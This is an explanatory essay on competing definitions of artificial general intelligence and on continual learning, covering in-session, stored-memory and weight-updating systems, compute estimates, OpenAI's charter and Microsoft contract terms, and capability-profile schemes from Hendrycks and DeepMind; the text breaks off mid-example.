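# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the data and compute needs of continually learning systems

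## What AGI and continual learning mean, and why most models stop learning at release

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems that could match people across a wide range of mental work, unlike systems built for a single job such as chess. There is no agreed definition. Some people define AGI by the work a system can do, some by its profile of cognitive abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and some by its ability to learn new things. Much of the disagreement is about learning. Most AI models have stopped learning by the time they are released, and the definitions differ on whether such a system could qualify as AGI.

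Continual learning, the ability in dispute, means lasting changes in what a system knows or does that come from its experience in deployment. Deployment is the period when a released system is in use, whether by customers or inside the company that made it. Software around a model can produce some of these changes even when the model itself stays the same, which causes much of the confusion.

### Where the term came from

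Mark Gubrud used the phrase first, in a 1997 paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind. He had in mind systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could stand in for a human mind in almost any kind of operation. Shane Legg came up with the same phrase independently in 2001, for a book that Ben Goertzel was planning. Goertzel and his co-author Cassio Pennachin took it as their title, and the book came out in 2007. (Legg is one of the authors of the DeepMind paper, so that part of the history is first-hand.)

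Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. They also wanted it to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" at its creation. The definition in the book that carried the name therefore already included learning after the system's creation. Gubrud's "acquire" is vaguer about timing, since a system could acquire all its general knowledge in training and none afterwards.

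Neither wording specifies what has to change inside the system when it learns. A model that solves an unfamiliar problem in one conversation but no longer has the solution in the next arguably meets Goertzel and Pennachin's condition during the first conversation.

### The usual life of a model

The argument now mostly concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, which in practice means a very long series of multiplications and additions governed by billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. The model takes in text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

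Training sets a model's weights, which start out random. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens, and after each batch an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further rounds of training follow, some using reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn more reward more likely. The developer then freezes the weights, tests the model for skill and dangerous behaviour, and releases it if the results are good enough. Every user of this frozen model gets the same weights, and their conversations don't change them.

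Developers improve frozen models by releasing new versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. OpenAI had earlier postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its own safety criteria. The postponement illustrates one advantage of freezing a model, which is that the developer can test a fixed version and hold it back before release. Test results from before release also still apply afterwards, for every user, provided nothing in the system changes. A single set of weights is also cheaper to serve than a different set for each customer.

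### Why a remembered name is usually not in the weights

A chatbot that greets a returning user by name usually hasn't learned the name through a change to its weights. It gets the name from its context window, which is the text and other input a model can take into account at one time. Within a conversation, the name is in the window because it appeared earlier. Between conversations, ordinary software saves a line of text such as "the user's name is Maria" and puts it back into the context window when the next conversation begins. If someone deletes that line, the next conversation starts without the name.

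ChatGPT's memory still works this way, though it is now more elaborate than a list of saved lines. When the feature launched in April 2024, it wrote notes only during a conversation, mostly on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process that goes through many past chats and writes an up-to-date summary, which users can read and correct. It can revise "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July" after the trip. According to OpenAI, the process changes the context that later conversations start from.

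### Four levels, and one mistake corrected four times

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort AI systems by where adaptation takes place and how long it lasts. They distinguish a frozen system from three levels of continual learning, labelled CL1 to CL3. Suppose a company's software stores all prices in cents, a coding assistant writes a function that treats them as dollars, and a developer corrects it. These four kinds of system can differ in what the assistant does the next time a price comes up.

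A **frozen** system carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the developer has to include any correction in every request. This definition is stricter than the usual one, in which "frozen" means only that a model's weights are fixed. A model with fixed weights can still be part of a system that adapts by other means, as it is in nearly all commercial assistants.

**Learning within a session (CL1).** The correction stays in the context window, and the assistant writes prices in cents for the rest of the session. When the developer opens a new session the next morning, the assistant uses dollars again. It is debatable whether this counts as continual learning, since nothing lasts beyond the session. Pacchiardi and colleagues include it because experience during use does change later behaviour, and a session can now be very long.

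**Learning through stored memory (CL2).** The assistant, or software attached to it, writes "prices are in cents" to a file outside the weights, and later sessions load the file into the context window. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a product of this kind, in which memories are files that developers can export, edit or roll back. Anthropic reports that Netflix uses it to carry corrections made by a person mid-conversation into later sessions. The hard part is deciding what is worth keeping before knowing what comes next, a problem that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) puts at the centre of memory design. For example, "prices are in cents" is a useful note, but "changed line 40 after a complaint" probably isn't.

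A scheduled process can also tidy the notes between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", which searches past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes and then revises the stored memory, either automatically or after a developer has reviewed the changes. If three developers on the team had each corrected the cents mistake in separate sessions, dreaming could combine their corrections into one shared note. The model's weights do not change. "We're not changing the model itself through dreaming," said Albert, speaking for Anthropic in *Anthropic introduces "dreaming," a system that lets AI agents learn*. Anthropic defines agent memory more narrowly than the four-level scheme in one respect. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, the company counts only what persists across sessions in a separate store,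 which excludes learning within a single conversation.

**Learning through changed parameters (CL3).** The correction changes the system's parameters. The assistant then writes prices in cents without needing a note, as a programmer who has worked at the company for a year would. Pacchiardi and colleagues include changes to the weights and to how an agent's parts connect. They exclude one-off retraining that a user starts by hand and new versions from the developer, such as the next GPT release. The updates can be separate for each user or pooled into one model. Pooling is risky in this case because some other company stores its prices in dollars.

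In the scheme's formal version, the system has an internal state *z*(*s*,*t*) after turn *t* of session *s*. This state may include earlier messages (the context), stored notes and the weights. The system's reply to an input *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution *p*( · | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*). After each turn, the input, the reply and any feedback from the environment together produce the next state. In a frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers regardless of who asks it or when. In the other three cases, some part of *z* changes, whether the context, the notes or the weights. Two copies of one product can therefore come to behave differently after release, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow a system's whole course of change.

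Current models transfer what they learn in the context window to their weights badly or not at all. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, say that existing models cannot effectively move what they pick up in context into long-term storage. An assistant may handle cents perfectly for six hours, but there is no standard procedure for making what it learned permanent when the session ends.

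### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to keep a model learning is to train it on each day's corrections and put the new weights into service. But this can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes it as the case in which "learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks". It happens because the same weights contribute to pricing code, database queries and French grammar, and training only on pricing code changes them in whatever way improves pricing code, with nothing to preserve the other skills. The coding assistant might become reliable at handling cents but noticeably worse at database queries. Losing a correction when a session ends is a different failure, because the system returns to its previous state with its old abilities intact. People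 also get rusty, so some forgetting is clearly compatible with general intelligence. The worry is that networks can forget a lot, possibly after very little new training.

### Learning continually, learning quickly and generalising

People often confuse continual learning with sample efficiency and generalisation. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Generalisation is how well it applies what it has learned to cases unlike the ones it learned from. A system can have any of the three without the others.

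A coding assistant that updates its weights every night and keeps every gain learns continually, but it learns very inefficiently if it needs five hundred corrections to stop writing amounts in dollars. Another assistant, with fixed weights and no stored memory, might learn the same lesson from a single remark and lose it when the session closes. It is sample-efficient but does not learn continually. A third might keep the lesson permanently for the checkout code but repeat the mistake in the refunds code, failing to generalise because it learned only a fact about one file. A better assistant would also start checking units elsewhere, such as whether a timer counts in seconds or milliseconds.

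The distinction matters for claims that continual learning is solved, or that AGI is impossible without it. A method that stops a network from forgetting does not by itself make it learn from fewer examples or supply new examples to learn from. Whether a system learns continually is nearly a yes-or-no question, while the speed and breadth of its learning are matters of degree. Much of what people admire in a good new employee is how quickly and broadly they learn.

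### Two rules of thumb for compute

Estimates of what all this costs rest on two approximations. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal points.

- Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens.
- Running a model takes about 2 × parameters for each token.

The 2 comes from each weight taking part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training needs that same forward calculation and then a backward one, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward calculation takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so training takes about six operations per weight per token.

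Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run equals about 30 billion such replies. One training pass over a 1,000-token correction takes 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, three times as much as running the model over the same text. By this count, a single update takes little compute, but the count leaves out things such as repeated passes, any rehearsal of old material to prevent forgetting, and the extra memory that training needs. In a "mixture of experts" model, only part of the network works on each token, so the formulas should use the number of active parameters. Very long contexts add work that neither formula includes.

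### Has anyone released a frontier model that learns in its weights?

As of December 2026, no leading developer of general-purpose models is publicly known to have released one that updates its own weights in use. A developer could have done so without announcing it, but the companies' announcements describe new versions and memory kept outside the model, which suggests that none has.

The word "dreaming" is confusing here because companies use it differently. OpenAI and Anthropic use it for the upkeep of stored memory, while Google researchers use it for part of a method that changes the model's weights. On 27 October 2026 Behrouz and Mirrokni published a post on that method, in which a model periodically stops taking input, moves recent information into its long-term weights, and then trains on examples it has generated. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index,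 And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that the experiments used open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, not Google's own Gemini, and that the new facts came from documents, not from conversations with users. It also reports that Google did not say how much compute a sleep cycle uses or give a plan for release, and that nobody outside the team had replicated the results.

A preprint of 16 November 2026 drew attention for claiming that a model had rewritten its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion parameters directly edited some of its weights with training tools switched off, and that its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Continual learning mostly means accumulating gains, but the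 model began each session from its original weights, so its gains did not carry over.

Some companies outside the largest developers do retrain models on data from their use. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells a platform that collects feedback from a customer's working applications and automatically retrains an open model on it, under human control. Its customers include the legal-software company Harvey. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has released new weights for its Composer model every few hours. A coding assistant retrained in either way could in principle learn to stop writing dollars without a note to remind it, but only after the next round of retraining, not as soon as the developer typed the correction.

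## AGI defined by the work a system can do

Commercial developers tend to define AGI as a system that can do enough of the work that people do, regardless of how it gained the ability. The company that stores its prices in cents can take the same attitude to its coding assistant, since it has little reason to care whether the assistant gets prices right because of a note, a retrained model or its original training, as long as it keeps doing so.

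Supporters of this view argue that people care about AGI because of its effects on wages, research and military power, which depend on what systems do. Suppose two systems produced the same work to the same standard for ten years, but only one had weights that kept changing. A definition that counted only that one as AGI would separate two systems with identical consequences. Outsiders can also check a system's work without seeing its weights, which most leading developers keep secret. An accountant, for example, can review accounts that an AI system prepared.

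In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed the employment test, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson thought the best way to pass the test was to build systems that people could teach as they teach each other, but the test doesn't require a system to learn.

Under this definition, a frozen model, whose weights don't change after release, can be AGI. People learn a lot on the job partly because they start out knowing little about it, whereas a model may have been trained on more tax law than an accountant reads in a career. Training can't supply what nobody had written down by the time of training, such as one client's habit of paying late. The definition doesn't settle whether a frozen model can do the work without such knowledge or pick up enough of it from its context window, so that has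 to be tested.

### OpenAI's charter, clause by clause

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention learning, and several of its words are hard to apply.

OpenAI doesn't specify how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and treats learning and adaptation as a separate dimension. By that definition, a frozen model can be highly autonomous. But autonomy over long periods may require some kind of learning. A system might work alone for 40 minutes without trouble and still need the same correction every week for a year, and that correction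 is a form of guidance.

"Systems" is broader than "models", so notes, tools and other software around a frozen model all count. The plural also leaves open whether one system must do most of the work or many specialised ones could share it. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used the singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a repost of a Verge item about exhibits in the Musk v. Altman trial.

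"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker, a specialist or the best person in the field, and it could refer to quality, speed or cost. Under the charter's wording, equalling people isn't enough. Paraphrases often loosen this requirement. Fortune (2025), for example, gave OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". It also added the word "cognitive", which isn't in the charter. The addition matters because plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, and no chatbot can do them without a capable robot.

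A definition of AGI as a system that can do "most" valuable work needs a unit, because counting jobs, tasks, hours or wages can give different answers. It also needs a date, because the work people do changes. Most people in 1800 worked in farming. Machines now do much of that work, and the economy has shifted to other kinds. If the list of valuable work keeps shifting towards whatever machines can't yet do, a system could automate an enormous amount of work and never reach "most".

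The phrase "economically valuable" makes the definition measurable, because people already pay for the work, but the measure depends on the society. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the charter favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. Her objection seems right about the word "intelligence", but it is weaker against a definition meant to pick out systems that would transform the economy.

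OpenAI has also used a looser definition in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, where AGI means AI systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. The charter partly answers the question of "smarter at what".

### What happened when money depended on the definition

When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it was licensing its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. A declaration of AGI could therefore limit what Microsoft received, and until October 2025 only OpenAI could make that declaration. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

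The companies had tried to tie the term to a number. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises a report by The Information that their agreement kept a definition close to the charter's and also required the systems to generate the maximum returns OpenAI allowed its early investors, around $100 billion. In the original report, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the condition is the "ability to generate" such profits, which is easier to meet than having earned them but much harder to verify.

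If the profit test was an extra condition, earning $100 billion would not have been enough, because the systems still had to outperform people at most work. That answers people who mock the test because a company could earn as much from something that isn't AGI, as Apple has from selling phones. The test is more likely to exclude a system that is AGI. If four companies had systems that could do every office job, competition might push prices close to the cost of electricity and chips, and none of them would make much profit. The condition makes sense as a contract term, because Microsoft wanted its money back before its rights lapsed, and a profit threshold protects that interest whatever AGI turns out to be.

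In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had verified one. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came first. In February 2026, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it.

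Two months later the revenue payments no longer depended on AGI. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the company pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the new wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and reports that The Verge reached the same conclusion. That is a natural reading, although neither company has said so. Over seven years, the companies went from the charter's definition to a profit figure and a panel of judges, and finally to payments with fixed dates. This suggests that they found the charter's definition a poor trigger for payments, but it doesn't prove the definition unusable, since they may have had other reasons to simplify the deal.

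### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a more careful version. It too defines AGI by capabilities rather than by the process that produces them, but it replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, measured against people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, which is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills").

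| Level | Performance | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
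| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A system reaches a level overall by performing at that level on most of the tasks, so it can be superhuman at chess problems but only emerging overall. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, as a choice about how people use a system, whereas OpenAI includes it in the definition. Morris and colleagues also count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. One of their objections to OpenAI's charter is that economic value seems to require deployment. A hospital might refuse for legal reasons to use a system that diagnoses better than its doctors, but the system would be just as capable.

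Morris and colleagues include learning in their grid as something a system does, but they leave its weight unclear. If learning a new skill is one task among hundreds, a system could fail at it and still perform well on "most" tasks. But they also call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality, and by that standard the failure would rule the system out as AGI. They don't require the skill to last, so learning within a single session may be enough, as it arguably is for Goertzel and Pennachin. (GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves.) A frozen model could therefore count as AGI under the grid, though less clearly than under the charter.

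### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might look back on this time as when AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote on 7 September that "AGI has arrived". He had already said in March that he thought AGI had effectively arrived.

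OpenAI's official claims were narrower. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and state of the art in professional work, computer use and several other fields. A page for business customers, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, published within about a week of the launch page, describes a model built for "all the work businesses need to get done". Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. A state-of-the-art model performs better than other AI systems but could still fall well short of the people who do the work.

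Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI had also been putting less weight on AGI for some months. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes principles Altman published in April as less centred on AGI than the company's 2018 charter.

The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a standard of evidence. The tests include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, and ten tasks chosen by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight as strong evidence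 of generality. Nobody had run the imitation game on Astra, or the Lovelace test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain, so for these two the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

AGI Society also makes a point that bears on OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "systems", in the plural. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the solution, and Astra formalised and checked it. If AGI means one system that can do most work, the proof is evidence about the internal model and can't simply be credited to Astra.

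### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval comes closer than any other published test to the charter's definition. OpenAI introduced it in September 2025 with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. To grade a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie.

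Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These results are probably the strongest evidence available that a frozen model could meet the charter's definition. But they include ties, in which the model didn't outperform the person, and they cover only work that a person does at a computer and hands over as a file.

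Unfortunately, Astra's launch materials did not include GDPval, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a version called GDPval-AA v2, which also covers 44 occupations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version. The ranking compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether Astra does better or worse than people, but it is evidence against Astra being a major advance in office work in general.

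OpenAI did publish results on three other tests of computer work, which Business Standard describes:

- OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol.
- Agents' Last Exam consists of realistic office tasks. Astra scored 59.3%.
- AutomationBench requires a model to carry out a business process with many steps, across several applications. Astra scored 41.4%.

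The lowest score is on the test that looks most like running part of a business unattended. However, none of the three percentages is a comparison with human workers, so a score of 59.3% could be better than most office staff would get or much worse, depending on how hard the tasks are and how strictly they are marked.

The comparison also depends on cost. Brockman argued at the launch that customers should look at the price per completed task, and OpenAI reported that Astra did software engineering tasks for about 57% less than Sol. But Live Science reports that Astra cost about 75% more per task on Artificial Analysis's general tests. An employer would want to compare the cost per task, including the wages of whoever checks the output, with the wage of a person doing the work. The charter does not specify whether "outperform" takes price into account.

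### Tasks and jobs

People are mostly employed in jobs that last for months, so even a perfect score on tests like these would not show that a system could do all of their work. Each GDPval task comes with instructions and files, and the model gets one attempt. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that this leaves out work that requires building up context or revising a draft after feedback. Learning on the job is central to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's doubts about current models.

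To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose a frozen system and a new employee each do 100 tasks a month. The system gets 6 wrong every month. The employee gets 15 wrong in the first month and then cuts the number by a third each month. By the fourth month the employee is making fewer errors than the system, between four and five, and by the end of the eighth has made fewer in total, about 43 against 48. Other things being equal, an employer filling the post for three years should prefer the employee, but a test of single tasks in the first month would put the system far ahead.

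Defenders of the work-based view can fairly reply that this objection applies to the tests rather than the definition. The charter refers to "work", and keeping a client for a year is work. A system that can't do this because it never learns the client's habits already fails the definition, without an added clause about learning. If a system succeeds by using a file of notes, or by making very few errors from the start, it didn't need to change its weights. Employers can also reorganise work around a system's weaknesses, as they already do for agency nurses and temporary clerks, who have to be useful on their first day in an unfamiliar building.

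I think the reply successfully defends the definition but gives up much of what made it attractive. An expert can judge a legal brief in an hour or two, but finding out whether a system can hold a job takes about as long as the job itself, and requires a real workplace and a person in a similar post for comparison. Developers update their models sooner than that. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after the original, so a six-month trial that began at the September launch would still have been running when the newer version was released.

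## AGI defined by a profile of human cognitive abilities

Some researchers define AGI by cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, instead of by jobs. They break general intelligence into parts, test an AI system on each part and compare the results with what people can do. The practical attraction of this approach is speed, since a psychologist can measure most of a person's mental abilities in an afternoon, without watching them work for six months.

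These definitions use human abilities as the standard because people are the only known example of general intelligence, and because psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to measure those abilities separately. Separate tests also suit the word "general". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age after the release of GPT-6 Astra that the G in AGI probably means that "there will never be a single test".

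### Ten domains, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed definition of this kind in *A Definition of AGI*. To count as AGI, a system must at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. They leave out physical skills and don't claim that their score predicts which jobs a system could automate.

The abilities in the profile come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember long strings of digits also tend to remember long strings of words, the method attributes both results to one underlying ability. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.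 Almost all major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow the theory to some extent.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to essays and long documents | 6 | 10 |
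| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
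| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities worth a few points each. In science, for example, a system gets one point for earning the top mark on the American Advanced Placement exam in physics, chemistry or biology, and two points for doing so in at least two of them. On pattern puzzles known as Raven's Progressive Matrices, it gets one point for reaching the 50th percentile of human scores and two for reaching the 90th. It can earn these points twice, once with the puzzles described in words and once with them shown as pictures.

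One point in the reasoning domain is for a simple kind of learning, measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by a hidden rule, is told only whether each choice is right or wrong, and has to notice when the rule changes. To earn the point, a system must make fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 did not earn it, although the test fits inside a single session.

The definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and passing a particular benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient. This should keep the definition from going out of date as soon as models master one benchmark, but it also means two careful graders can reach different totals. *Continual Learning*, a blog post otherwise sympathetic to the approach, criticizes the paper for giving little detail on how each ability was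 scored.

### The 90% ceiling

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from storing new memories. The storage tests take place in a new session, so that the system can't look back through its context window, and with external tools such as internet search switched off. The grader typically presents new material, gives the system "48 hours' worth of experiences" and then asks about the material. It includes the faces and names of strangers, a 3,000-word story, a film, a phone number and an invented cipher. One point is for applying a user's preferences and corrections a week later without a reminder, as a coding assistant would need to do for a company that stores its prices in cents.

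A system with no long-term storage loses all 10 points in that domain, so even if it is perfect at everything else, it can score at most 90% and is not AGI under this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a high total would be misleading, because the system would have a kind of amnesia.

This may not exclude every frozen model. A model with fixed weights can still keep a file of notes, and it is debatable whether the ban on external tools covers a built-in notes file. ChatGPT had been saving notes between conversations for more than a year when GPT-5 scored zero, which suggests that the graders either didn't count the notes or found them inadequate. If a grader did count them, a model could plausibly use a text file to earn about half of the storage points, for preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations and phone numbers. Faces, voices, films and diagrams would be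 harder. The highest possible score for a frozen model would then be nearer 95%.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, gives a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He puts a 50% chance on a company having publicly released a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half of the storage points even with full marks elsewhere. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but they think storage needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

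*Continual Learning* takes the opposite view of timing, arguing that two scores of zero give no trend to extrapolate, so any confident date for AGI is an illusion. But the scoring may partly explain the missing trend. If a system has to pass a test to get the point, one that remembers half of what it should can score the same as one that remembers nothing.

The case of Henry Molaison also complicates the idea that storage is essential. After brain surgery in 1953, he could not form lasting new memories of facts and events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are describing the full abilities of a well-educated adult, not the minimum for being intelligent, and that Molaison needed care for the rest of his life. That is fair, but their definition is then stricter than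 the ordinary meaning of "general intelligence".

### "Capability contortions"

Users may not notice that a model lacks long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths cover for its weaknesses and create an illusion of generality. Their main example is the long context window, which lets a developer load an entire codebase so that the assistant seems to know the project. They argue that this uses a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

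Their other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the context window. They think this hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what is already in its weights and has no store of its own experience that it can update. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that keeps adjusting as the system works.

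The claim that these workarounds fail over weeks is an empirical one about the systems of 2025, and better engineering could overturn it. The word "illusion" is harder to justify, because a company is not fooled when its assistant gets prices right by using a note. The distinction between learning and relying on notes matters more to someone predicting how the assistant will handle a task whose useful lesson is hard to write down.

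Hendrycks and colleagues also allow this kind of workaround. One point in general knowledge is for current affairs, such as who is president of the United States, and the grader leaves search on for it. A person would normally know the answer from having read the news. With search off, a model with no storage would have no information about events after its training, and its highest possible score would fall to 89%.

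### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a rival scheme in March 2026. They object that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they want evaluators to measure it too.

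The profile separates learning, which is acquiring knowledge or a skill, from memory, which is keeping it. A system that can recall old facts but can't replace one that has changed has a learning problem. If it takes in the new fact but loses it a week later, the problem is memory. Learning includes picking up skills through practice, watching others and rewards. Memory includes forgetting, since outdated information gets in the way.

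The tests would work in three steps:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent body checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of those people the system beats. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall total.

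Burnell and colleagues consider a system to have a significant weakness if it falls below the median person in any of the ten faculties. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample in each. They would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty. They say that systems should be able to retain what they learn over time, but they deliberately take no position on how, so a notes file could count as memory if it works well enough.

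### One system, two verdicts

Suppose the coding assistant has frozen weights, a built-in notes file and full marks in nine of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use. With its notes, it recalls facts after a week better than 70% of people do. But it barely improves with practice, and it outperforms only 10% of people in learning overall.

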